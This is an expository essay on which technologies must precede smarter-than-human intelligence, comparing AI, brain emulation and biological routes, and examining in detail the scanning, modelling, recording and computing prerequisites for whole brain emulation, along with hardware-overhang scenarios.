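# Which technologies must come first on the path to smarter-than-human intelligence

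## What are the routes, and what does it mean for a technology to come first?

Superhuman intelligence, also called superintelligence, is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains of interest. A machine that can only play chess does not qualify, even if it beats everyone. A computer program could meet this definition, and so in principle could a living brain. Researchers have proposed several different ways to create such an intellect, and they disagree about which will work first, which is easiest and whether some are possible only after others.

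In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) named four possible routes: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary for an online reading group, lists five routes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014): artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. Vinge did not name whole brain emulation. Networks and organisations make groups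 more capable without producing a new kind of individual mind, so the dispute about order mostly concerns the other four.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Superhuman intelligence, as defined above, requires more than AI+ but perhaps less than AI++. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work, is near the bottom of this scale, so a system could be an AGI without being superhuman.

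An enabling technology is one that a route uses. It is a prerequisite if the route cannot work at all without it; otherwise it only helps.

### The routes

One route is to build AI without copying the brain, choosing designs because they work, whether or not neurons do anything similar. Chalmers divides this approach into direct programming, where people write the whole program; machine learning, where they write a learning algorithm and expose it to a suitable environment; and artificial evolution, where they vary a population of programs and select among them. In 2010 he doubted that direct programming would succeed but ruled out none of the three. Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, contrasts a mathematical "top-down" approach, which would probably force programmers to understand their system deeply, with approaches that rely on brute computing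 power and could succeed without such understanding.

Brain-inspired AI, or neuromorphic AI, borrows principles from the brain without copying its biological detail. Bostrom points out that we already know some of these principles, including that the brain is a neural network, learns by reinforcement, and processes perceptions in a hierarchy. He suggests that a few more such discoveries might let someone build a working AI long before anyone fully understands the brain. The boundary with the previous route is blurry, since an engineer can take one idea from neuroscience and the rest from elsewhere.

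Brain emulation, or uploading, copies a particular brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes the aim as a computational model that matches a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail. In the version Bostrom sketches, technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and scan them with an array of microscopes. Software would map the neural connections, combine the map with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a large computer. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, commented on Grace's post that inferring useful principles from brains and copying them in detail lie on a continuum, and that growing understanding could make emulations cheaper to run or yield other kinds of AI along the way.

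A perfect emulation would only be as intelligent as the person it copies. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Brain emulation is not extendible in this sense, because beyond a certain point a more accurate emulation does not produce a better mind. This route therefore needs a further step, such as modifying the emulated brain or running many copies together on fast hardware until they design something smarter. Whether speed alone would be enough depends on what counts as smarter than human. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind running very fast "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would ever add up to a human insight. Chalmers stipulates that speed does not count as intelligence. A fast emulation has a better claim to being smarter than human if the test is performance, though it would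 still fail at anything a human could not work out given unlimited time.

Genetic and medical enhancement starts from biological people. Genetic methods include editing the genome directly and embryo selection, which is choosing among embryos by a genetic score that predicts a trait. Medical methods include drugs and surgery. Chalmers expects these methods to be limited because biological tissue is slow and the brain's architecture may impose a further limit. He suspects that enhancement that keeps a biological core would be at best the first stage of a longer process. Even a generation of people somewhat smarter than today's smartest would fall short of the definition.

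Brain-computer interfaces connect a nervous system to a computer, often through implanted electrodes. On this route to superhuman intelligence, the added hardware would replace or extend part of what the brain does. Vinge's "intelligence amplification" was a much wider category that included human-computer chess teams, better software for group work and the internet, none of which requires surgery. Chalmers counts people with nonbiological parts in their cognitive systems as artificial, so a sufficiently intelligent implant user would be an AI+. It is simpler to class implants with human enhancement, because the work starts from a living person and has to be safe for that person.

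### Must, will and ought

"A comes before B" can be a requirement (B cannot exist without A), a forecast (A will arrive before B) or a recommendation (A ought to arrive before B). Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the others.

A brain emulation requires some means of scanning a brain in enough detail. This is true regardless of the year or what anyone wants. It is almost true by definition, because an emulation reproduces a particular brain, which can't be done without information about that brain.

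For a forecast, take the survey by Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*. They asked 67 experts in early 2025 about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The respondents thought brain simulations the likeliest kind of system to support experience in principle, yet they judged that the first digital minds would most likely be machine-learning systems. The best-suited technology, in other words, need not be the earliest. (The survey was about consciousness, and Caviola and Saad say that it probably over-represents people who find digital minds plausible or important, so it is of little use as evidence about superhuman intelligence.)

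In the same survey, 89% of respondents judged digital minds unlikely to arrive before AGI. This forecast does not mean that digital minds depend on AGI. Caviola and Saad caution that the answers may partly reflect confidence that AGI is close and greater uncertainty about digital minds, rather than a strong belief that one must follow the other.

Under the heading "Competent humans first, please", Bostrom argues that the most attractive path might be to enhance human biological cognition before building machine superintelligence, so that more capable people would oversee the transition. This is a recommendation rather than a prediction, since he writes in the same article that several paths should eventually lead to superintelligence and that nobody knows which will get there first. He even expects enhancement to bring machine superintelligence sooner, because smarter people would make faster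 progress in computer science. One can therefore consistently hold that enhancement ought to come first, expect AI to come first, and think that neither requires the other.

The requirement restricts which orders are possible. The forecast is about the order of arrival, and the recommendation is about the preferred order, the one that would lead to the best or safest outcome. Somebody who mistakes "enhancement should come first" for "enhancement must come first" will conclude that AI is at least as far off as enhancement, and will prepare for AI too late.

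### All of the prerequisites, any of the routes

Routes are alternatives: one is enough. Prerequisites are not alternatives, since a route needs all of its own. A route therefore arrives when its last prerequisite does, and superhuman intelligence arrives by whichever route is earliest. If $T_p$ is the date at which prerequisite $p$ becomes available, then

$$T_{\text{route}} = \max_{p} T_p \qquad \text{and} \qquad T_{\text{superhuman}} = \min_{\text{routes}} T_{\text{route}}$$

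The work of putting the pieces together takes time as well, and one can treat it as one more prerequisite.

Suppose that one route needs three technologies, which arrive in 2035, 2040 and 2060, and that a rival route needs two, which arrive in 2045 and 2050. The first route is ready in 2060 and the rival in 2050, so superhuman intelligence comes in 2050. Yet in 2041 the first route has two of its three technologies and the rival has none. If the first route's 2035 technology arrived five years earlier, neither route would be ready sooner, but if its 2060 technology arrived in 2048, the first route would be ready before the rival. The number of finished technologies is therefore a poor guide to which route will be ready first, and an advance brings a route's date forward only if it speeds up the technology that would otherwise arrive last.

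Nobody knows the dates, so the model is more useful with probabilities, though the ones here are also invented. Suppose a route has three prerequisites, each with a 50% chance of being ready by 2050. If they are independent, the chance that all three are ready is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If they are perfectly correlated, so that either all three are ready in time or none is, the chance is 50%. Now suppose there are two routes, each with a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. If they are independent, the chance that both fail is 25%, so the chance that at least one arrives is 75%. If they are perfectly correlated, that chance stays at 50%. Correlation between prerequisites therefore makes a single route more likely to be completed, while correlation between routes makes having several of them less reassuring (or less alarming).

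Engineers use the same structure to study reactor accidents, in diagrams called fault trees. An AND gate requires everything beneath it to happen, while an OR gate requires only one thing. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree for superintelligent AI. Its top event is a catastrophe, not just the arrival of the technology, and requires six conditions to hold together. One is that people build an AI able to improve itself, which they could do in various ways. Barrett and Baum did not assign probabilities to the tree because many of the quantities were too uncertain.

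*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) assigns a probability to each of many events that would all have to happen, multiplies them, and argues that the "cascade of probabilities" makes even 3% hard to justify. The forecast predates three years of fast progress in AI and is more useful now as an illustration of the method. Multiplication is the right operation for an AND gate, provided that each factor is the chance of that event given that the earlier ones have happened, and that each event is truly necessary. Mistakes on either point compound over a long list. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to about 35%, so including a few steps that are helpful but not necessary can make a likely outcome look improbable.

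The opposite mistake is to judge a route by the prospects of each part separately. Grace reports that the technologies for emulation (scanning, translating the scans into a model, and hardware to run it) looked attainable by very roughly mid-century. If that meant a 50% chance for each, and the three were independent, emulation would have a one-in-eight chance by then. Full independence is unlikely, though. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes substantial advances since 2008 in all the core capabilities it lists, and credits parallel improvements in hardware and software. When one cause drives several components, the chance of getting all three is higher than one in eight.

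Different routes can also depend on the same causes. Vinge was more confident that one route would succeed because there were several, but he also wrote that the first three of his four depend largely on better computer hardware. Suppose, for illustration, that sufficient hardware had a 60% chance of arriving by some date. The combined chance of success by then for all the routes that need it could not exceed 60%, however many there were. A route with different obstacles would add more to the overall chance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that emulation has different technical bottlenecks from deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on which current AI is based, so a stall in one might not slow the other equally.

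### Why "must" is hard to establish

People in this debate often claim that one technology must precede another, but few of these claims hold up under scrutiny. Often the first technology is helpful but not necessary. Vinge, for example, thought it probably foolish to expect human-level machine intelligence before there was hardware as powerful as a human brain. But he conceded that weaker hardware might be enough if people were willing to settle for a mind that was literally slow, though he called this exception far-fetched. So on his account, powerful hardware is needed for a mind that thinks at human speed, and it makes the software easier to find by trial and error. Those are good reasons to forecast that the hardware will come first, but they don't show that it must.

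Enabling technologies can also substitute for one another. Bostrom says that massive amounts of hardware could, to a certain extent, replace deep mathematical insight. A requirement for both insight and hardware (an AND gate) can then contain a choice between mixes of the two (an OR gate), such as much insight with some hardware or little insight with a great deal of hardware. Bostrom's extreme case, AIXI, shows the limits of this substitution. Researchers can already write down this mathematical design for a superintelligent agent, but it would need a physically impossible amount of computing power.

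Even a true prerequisite is needed only for its own route. Brain emulation requires a brain scanner, but an AI not based on brain scans could arrive without one. To show that a technology must precede superhuman intelligence whatever the route, one would need a complete list of routes and evidence that each requires the technology. Computer hardware is the most plausible candidate on Vinge's list, but by his description the biological route does not depend on it. His 1993 list also did not include brain emulation, which is now one of the main contenders.

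## What must exist before a human brain can be emulated?

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) described three things needed to upload a human brain. The first is a computer with roughly the brain's computing power. The second is a "good enough" model of how the state of each small brain unit, such as a synapse, cell or cluster of cells, changes as it interacts with the others. The third is a way to take apart a real brain and record each unit, its internal state and its connections. Hanson compared uploading to porting software to a new kind of machine. A programmer who knows the language can port a program without understanding how the program works, and people might likewise upload a brain while knowing little about how it produces intelligence.

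Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, worked this idea out in a technical roadmap, which grew out of a workshop in Oxford. They also give a formal definition. At each moment $t$ a brain has a state $x(t)$. It receives an input $I$ and produces an output $O(t)$:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

A computer model has its own state $X(t)$ and its own rule $F$ for changing it. The model simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if $F$ is also the same as the brain's rule $f$, so that the outputs match because the internal workings match. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make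 one up.

A scan supplies the starting state in these equations. A functional model supplies $F$, the rules for how each type of neuron and synapse responds and changes. Recordings of living brains help researchers find and check $F$, which a computer must then apply repeatedly. Brains probably contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences grow, so any model will drift away from the original's exact course. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an error smaller than the brain's own noise would be good enough.

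*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of the same report (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), proposes minimum requirements for a model to count as an emulation. The model must include approximately all of the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses, represent different types of cell, and run at the timescale of spikes, the brief electrical pulses with which most neurons signal. Each neuron must be at least a "point neuron", a single unit without internal geometry. A model that meets these requirements is only a candidate, and might still be a bad copy of the brain.

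These conditions do not include learning. In the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, the report's project lead, argues for a longer list that adds hormones and other modulatory systems, some non-neuronal cells, and changes in the wiring due to activity. He says that no existing model has all of these components. The longer list is the relevant one for superhuman intelligence, because an emulated scientist who could not form new memories would make little progress on a research project.

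An emulation also needs a body and surroundings, real or virtual. Hanson thought an upload with no connection to the world would probably go mad, but that very crude fingers and eyes or ears might be enough for work such as writing novels or doing mathematics. Others argue that a person's skills and moods depend on the particular limbs and body chemistry they had, which would make the body much harder to supply. People lose limbs and receive cochlear implants without becoming someone else, which supports Hanson's view.

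### Preserving and scanning the tissue

Researchers can currently map whole nervous systems at synaptic resolution only after death. They fix the tissue's structure with chemicals, then cut it into sections, often just tens of nanometres thick, for the electron microscope. Synapses are 200 to 800 nanometres wide, and the cleft between the two cells is 20 to 30 nanometres. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres across. Connectomics researchers therefore want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres wide. At a spacing of 20 nanometres, one millimetre of axon runs through 50,000 images, and some human axons run from the brain to the lower spine. A lost or damaged section can interrupt the tracing of an axon.

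At 10 nanometres, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains about $5 \times 10^{17}$ voxels. The fastest electron microscopes, which scan with 91 beams at once, manage up to 200 million voxels a second once one allows for downtime. Twenty of them would therefore need

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{17}}{20 \times (2 \times 10^{8})} \approx 1.25 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds},$$

or about four years of continuous work. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives this as a calculation, and it is easy to misread as an account of something that has already happened. Nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain at synaptic resolution, and no mouse connectome exists. The largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has densely reconstructed is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain.

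A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain. Scanning it at the same speed would take about 190,000 machine-years, so a ten-year scan would need around 19,000 microscopes. One advanced instrument costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, and only a handful of facilities own several. At two bytes per voxel, the raw images would fill about 2.4 zettabytes, or 15% of the world's digital storage in 2025 by one estimate. But researchers have compressed such images 128-fold without spoiling the reconstruction, which would reduce the total to about 19 exabytes, an amount that is expensive to store but not a barrier in principle.

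A more awkward problem is that electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but very little of their chemistry. The images don't show which receptors a synapse has or which ion channels a cell has, although these help determine how strongly the synapse acts and how easily the cell fires. In Hanson's terms, such a scan records the units and their connections but misses much of each unit's internal state.

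Expansion microscopy may help with this. Technicians embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water, enlarging the tissue until synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. They can also stain particular proteins in different colours. One such method, LICONN, resolves details of about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth, and its developers traced neurons about as accurately as the best electron-microscope projects do. Imaging a thousandth of a cubic millimetre took them 6.5 hours, so a whole cubic millimetre would take about nine months on one microscope. However, they used a standard, fairly cheap instrument, and faster optics exist.

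The choice of stains matters because the process destroys the brain. Researchers who discover after scanning a mouse that they should have stained another protein can use another mouse, but they can't rescan a particular person. They should therefore know which details the functional model needs before they scan that person, so the prerequisites also depend on each other.

### From images to a connectome

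Turning a stack of images into a connectome requires tracing every neuron through the stack. Software first aligns the images and then marks which voxels belong to which cell. It mistakenly splits some neurons into pieces and merges others together, and people have to find and correct these errors by hand. This proofreading has been the largest expense. Schons reports that it takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit-fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much larger and has many more branches.

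The first connectome, of the roundworm *C. elegans*, appeared in 1986 after about 15 years of work, much of it with coloured pens on printed images. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* puts its cost at around $16,500 per neuron in today's money, or about $5 million for 300 neurons. Recent projects on larval zebrafish cost roughly $100 per neuron. That is a 165-fold fall in about four decades, but the remaining distance is much greater:

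| Cost per neuron | Mouse (70 million neurons) | Human (86 billion neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $10 | $700 million | $860 billion |
| $1 | $70 million | $86 billion |
| $0.01 | $0.7 million | $860 million |

The top row understates the current cost because it applies the per-neuron cost for a baby fish to mammalian neurons, which are harder to trace. Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents. At that rate, proofreading a human brain would cost $86 trillion.

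In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published an estimate for mapping the whole mouse brain, which Schons summarises. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and proofreading would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron. Proofreading would account for more than 95% of the total cost. Twenty electron microscopes would run for about five years, and the whole project would take up to 17 years.

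Schons now thinks a mouse connectome could take about five years and $100 million, or less than $1.50 per neuron, mostly because software has begun to do the proofreading. Later in the same essay, he writes that the first one would cost in the low hundreds of millions. For a first human connectome, he multiplies by about a thousand to get roughly $100 billion, which is close to the $1 row of the table. These figures are projections from methods that researchers have demonstrated on small samples, and nobody has yet mapped a mammalian brain at anything near such a price. Still, the change since 2023 is large enough that the Wellcome figures are no longer a safe guide to the cost.

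### The rules that neurons follow

Even a perfect connectome would show only how the brain's neurons are connected. Emulating the brain also requires equations for how its neurons and synapses behave, and the correct parameter values for those equations.

One of the simplest models is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It treats the cell's membrane as an electrical circuit that charges up and slowly leaks:

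$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = -(u - u_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I(t)$$

Here $u$ is the voltage across the membrane, $u_{\text{rest}}$ its resting value, $I$ the incoming current, $R$ the membrane's resistance and $\tau$ the time over which the charge leaks away. When $u$ reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and the voltage resets. A computer can run this model with 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of sodium and potassium through the membrane, takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations. More detailed models divide each neuron into compartments, so that different branches can behave differently, or simulate the individual atoms of an ion channel. Simulating atoms is hopeless for a whole brain, since even on high-performance hardware such simulations reach only a few microseconds.

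Nobody knows which level of detail is sufficient. Besides neurons and synapses, an emulation might need glial cells, hormones, direct electrical junctions between neurons, or the hundreds of small proteins that neurons use as slow chemical signals. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* treats this as a question that only experiments can settle, by adding details to models of small animals and seeing which ones make the models better match the real animals.

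Experiments on the worm have shown that wiring alone is not enough to emulate a brain. Randi and colleagues activated neurons one at a time with light and watched how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often did not follow the routes expected from the anatomy, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. A model built only from the connectome would get the pairs affected by these chemicals wrong, however accurate the connectome was.

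Brain emulation is held back mostly by a lack of data. Schons points out that a single computer chip of the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, while the worm C. elegans has about 300. A map of the worm's wiring has existed since 1986. If wiring and computing power were the main obstacles, someone would probably have emulated the worm decades ago. Modellers still lack the measurements they need to set a model's parameters, such as how excitable each cell is, how strong each synapse is, and how quickly each synapse recovers. Even a model of a single neuron with a few synapses has at least hundreds of these parameters. Different parameter values can also produce the same activity, so a model may match the recordings even though its parameters are wrong.

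There is some evidence that an emulation's parameters can be inferred from scans. Holler and colleagues recorded from pairs of neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same tissue under an electron microscope. They found that the size of a synapse reliably predicted its strength. If similar relationships hold for other properties, a sufficiently detailed scan could supply many of these parameters without any recording from the brain being emulated.

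The rules of learning are harder to work out than the rules for how neurons respond from moment to moment. A response takes milliseconds, so an experimenter can attach an electrode to a neuron, vary its input and record its output many times. Learning changes synapses over minutes, hours or days, through chains of molecular reactions that are difficult to follow in living tissue. Scanning all of a brain's synapses also destroys them, so the same brain can't be scanned before and after an animal learns something. Researchers can compare scans of trained and untrained animals, but because these show different synapses in different brains, researchers have to infer the change rather than observe it.

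Modellers have candidate learning rules. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse grows stronger if the sending neuron fires some tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker if the order is reversed. The basic rule fails when neurons fire in bursts or at varying rates, and more elaborate versions correct for this by tracking several spikes or the flow of calcium. No one knows whether any of these rules would stay accurate over a month of ordinary life. Mistakes about learning are also likely to do more damage than mistakes about how neurons respond, because a wrong learning rule alters the network, which then keeps learning by the same wrong rule. A model could behave convincingly for a few minutes but become a different person, or stop resembling a person at all, by the end of the year.

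### Recordings of living brains

Recordings serve two purposes: to set the parameters of a model and to test it on activity that the modellers did not use. For both, the ideal would be to record every spike of every neuron in a moving animal. No one has done this in any species, as the figures from the two editions of the 2025 report show:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped at synaptic resolution | Best simultaneous recording of single neurons |
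|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | about ten connectomes | about half of the neurons |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | about 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | complete | tens of thousands of neurons |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre | about 1 million neurons |
| Human | 86 billion | about 1 cubic millimetre | tiny samples, in clinical settings |

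The recordings in the last column are also short and often slow. Most come from calcium imaging, in which genetically modified neurons glow when they are active, and the glow usually changes too slowly to reveal individual spikes. Electrodes are fast enough but reach fewer cells and damage the tissue they pass through. The worm has a tiny nervous system but is hard to record because it keeps moving. Its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, and its body bends into shapes that current tracking software can't follow. Schons offers this difficulty as a reply to people who think the lack of an emulated worm proves that emulation is hopeless. The reply has some force, but it also implies that researchers can spend forty years failing to emulate a small brain whose wiring diagram is known.

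In large brains the obstacle is more basic, because current instruments cannot record enough of the neurons' activity. Schons estimates that emulation would need 200 measurements per second from each neuron, or 17 trillion per second for a human brain's 86 billion neurons. The best optical recordings take about 20 per second from each of a million neurons, which is too few by a factor of about 860,000, and light does not reach deep into a living brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* expects whole-brain recording in mammals to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Structural scanning does not need this speed because it is done on dead tissue.

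To get round this problem, the report recommends that researchers record and scan the same small animals, learn from them how structure and chemistry determine activity, and then apply those lessons to scans of larger brains. A group from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google has begun to do this with a larval zebrafish. After hundreds of attempts, they recorded about 70,000 of its neurons during behavioural tasks, then scanned the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. They also published a benchmark, ZAPBench, in which a model is given 10 seconds of activity and has to predict the next 30.

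Under this plan, recordings of some living brains are necessary, because nobody could find or check the functional model without them. If the relationship between structure and function carries over from fish and mice to people, it is unnecessary to record all the neurons in the human brain to be emulated. Otherwise, human emulation would need a kind of recording that no known method can provide. Carrying the relationship over to people seems to me the most uncertain step in the programme.

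### Computing power

The hardware required depends on the functional model, so it is as uncertain as the model. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap gave a range of $10^{15}$ to $10^{30}$ operations per second for a human brain, depending on the level of detail. In 1994, Hanson had assumed $10^{15}$ as an example.

The 2025 report limits the question to two levels of detail. The simpler one uses integrate-and-fire neurons. The more detailed one gives each neuron five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments and includes synapses that weaken and recover over short periods. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model needs about $10^{19}$ operations per second and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory.

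Synapses account for most of the computation. With 3,000 to 6,000 synapses per neuron, a human brain has roughly 260 to 520 trillion of them. A conventional simulation updates each one 10,000 times a second. That makes 2.6 to 5.2 × $10^{18}$ updates per second, so two to four operations per update are enough to reach $10^{19}$ operations per second.

Computers of this size exist. When the report came out, the company xAI had assembled a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, a type widely used for AI, with a theoretical peak above $10^{20}$ operations per second. But a brain model would run much slower than the peak, because its chips would spend most of their time waiting for data. Processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while the speed at which chips read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of the links between chips 1.4-fold.

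Modellers can avoid much of the arithmetic by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives, which cuts operations roughly a hundredfold. But the computer must still hold every synapse in memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing 1 to 3 petabytes would require 12,500 to 37,500 H100s. Schons's figure of 20,000 chips for one human simulation falls within that range.

Neither level of detail includes long-term learning, hormones or glial cells. If accurate neuron models turn out to need hundreds of compartments, the computing requirement will rise again. With that caveat, computing power is the prerequisite closest to being met, and a shortage of it no longer explains why nobody has emulated a brain.

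Existing hardware can simulate as many neurons as a human brain has, but emulation also requires data on how those neurons connect. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 chips, at 1/120 of natural speed. They had no human connectome, so they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one team member's brain, at a resolution a million times coarser than the width of a cell, and allowed an average of 600 synapses per neuron. The model does not contain any particular person's connections, so by the definitions above it is a simulation.

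### What researchers have built so far

The worm has the longest record of emulation attempts. OpenWorm, an open project that began in 2011, combines the connectome with a simulated body and can produce basic crawling. Its builders had measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels and used measurements from other species for many of the rest. In the version that the 2025 report describes, signals pass from the nervous system to the body but not back. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, sends signals in both directions and reproduces the worm's zigzag movement towards a goal. Neither model reproduces the worm's full behaviour, which includes learning to avoid a smell it associates with harm.

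Fly researchers have moved faster since they obtained a connectome. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model in *Nature* that covers the 140,000 neurons of an adult fly's brain. As Schons describes it, they fed artificial sugar signals into the taste neurons and let the activity spread through the real wiring, with each neuron's response depending on the strength of its connections and whether they excite or inhibit. The activity roughly matched recordings from real flies, and the model correctly predicted parts of the circuits for feeding and grooming. This is impressive given how little the team knew about individual cells, and it suggests that wiring largely determines some simple reflexes. But most of the simulated neurons were silent during the test, and the model does not reproduce flight, courtship or learning.

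The maps have continued to improve. A connectome of the male fly's central nervous system (2026) covers about 166,000 neurons. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, through which the brain controls the legs and wings. Models of the brain alone need a substitute for the nerve cord.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems claimed to have produced an embodied fly, a brain model that controls a virtual body. Zanichelli and colleagues disclose that Shiu, also a co-author of the 2025 report, holds equity in the company. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault replied that no fly had been uploaded. He is right under the definitions in this section, because an upload would need the state of one particular fly, including whatever it had learned, and no existing functional model could supply the rules for changing that state.

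A simulated body that moves is weaker evidence for a brain model than it looks. Someone has to write software that turns the activity of model neurons into leg movements, and that software may produce much of the walking itself. The 2026 "digital sphinx" study raises this problem by asking whether a worm's connectome can drive a fly's body. If it could, a virtual fly's walking would be little evidence that the fly's own wiring had been modeled correctly. A better test would disturb the model and the animal in the same way, for example by silencing the same neurons, and compare the results.

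Schons expects a well-validated emulation of a fly or a larval zebrafish within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a mouse in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human brain by the late 2040s for tens of billions, though he says the costs could be ten times higher and the human date 20 to 50 years later. Anders Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) had earlier used repeated random draws to estimate arrival dates. The first human emulations on Schons's schedule would combine data from many brains, so they would resemble a typical human brain, not any particular person's. Uploading a particular person would also require capturing that person's memories and personality, and Schons gives no date for that.

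## Does it matter which part of brain emulation is finished last?

No human emulation can run until a scan, a functional model and a big enough computer all exist, so whichever comes last sets the date. The order also affects what happens in the months after that date, because the parts that are ready early keep improving until the last one is finished. Chips get cheaper, and factories make more of them. If a scan or a model is still missing in 2050, the world will by then have far more computing power to run emulations on than it had in 2030. Researchers use the term "hardware overhang" for computing power already in place beyond what the first working emulation needs.

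Suppose the world has 40 million AI chips and one emulation needs 20,000 of them to run at human speed. Even if the chips did nothing else, at most

$$\frac{40{,}000{,}000}{20{,}000} = 2{,}000$$

emulations could run at once. Now suppose the last component arrives some years later, after programmers have cut the requirement a hundredfold, to 200 chips. The same 40 million chips could then run 200,000 emulations from the first day. A tenfold cut together with ten times as many chips would have the same effect.

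Programmers alone would struggle to achieve a hundredfold cut, because an emulation needs so many chips mainly to hold every synapse in memory. Two hundred chips with 80 gigabytes each hold 16 terabytes, which is about three-quarters of a bit per synapse if a human brain has 170 trillion synapses, and less if it has more. Much of the saving would have to come from chips with more memory, or from models that merge or leave out most of the synapses.

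An owner could also use the surplus to run emulations faster. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, assumes that the cost of an emulation rises roughly in line with its speed, up to ten million times human speed. On that assumption, the hardware for 2,000 ordinary emulations could instead run 20 at a hundred times human speed. Chips like today's probably couldn't do this. A conventional simulation takes 10,000 steps per simulated second, and the chips have to exchange signals while it runs. At a hundred times human speed, each step would have to finish in one microsecond, which is roughly the time a message takes to cross a network between chips. With such machines, an overhang would mostly increase the number of emulations rather than their speed.

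### Three possible endings

If computing power comes last, Sandberg expects plenty of warning, because emulations of smaller animals would show that the method works while a human brain was still too big to run. Anyone could then use the trend in chip prices to estimate when a human one would become affordable. The first human emulation would use all the computing power its builders could afford, so there would be only one or a few. It might also run slowly, since running at a tenth of the speed takes about a tenth of the processing power, though just as much memory. The economist James Miller suggested in 2008 that a group with $300 million would rent hardware instead of buying it, and could get about $3 billion worth for the thousand hours it needed for a demonstration. The first group's lead would be small, because rivals with the same scan and model would need only a computer of the same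 size, and nobody could run many more emulations until factories had made more chips.

If scanning comes last, the arrival of brain emulation is still fairly predictable, because scanning a human brain is a large engineering project and outsiders would notice somebody installing thousands of microscopes. But by the time the scan was finished, there could be far more computing power available than one emulation needs, so many could run at once, as fast as the hardware permitted. They might all be copies of very few people, as Sandberg points out, because the first scan would be expensive and copying the file would cost almost nothing. Thousands of workers would then share the same skills and blind spots. The group that owned the file would have a lead until a rival made its own scan, which could take years, or someone stole the file.

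The answer also depends on computer security. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that emulation is comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights over computing time, and more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing time is easy to steal. Someone who steals an emulation still needs computers to run it on, so having a lot of spare computing power on badly secured machines is worse than having either spare computing power or poor security alone.

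The arrival of brain emulation is hardest to predict if functional models are finished last. A breakthrough in neuroscience could come after decades of apparent failure, when most people had stopped paying attention. Computers would have improved in the meantime, so a great many emulations could run at once, and they could run faster if the newer chips exchanged signals quickly enough. The group that made the breakthrough might gain a long lead, because an equation or a set of parameters is easier to keep secret than a building full of microscopes. But if the group published them, anyone with a suitable scan could use them the same day.

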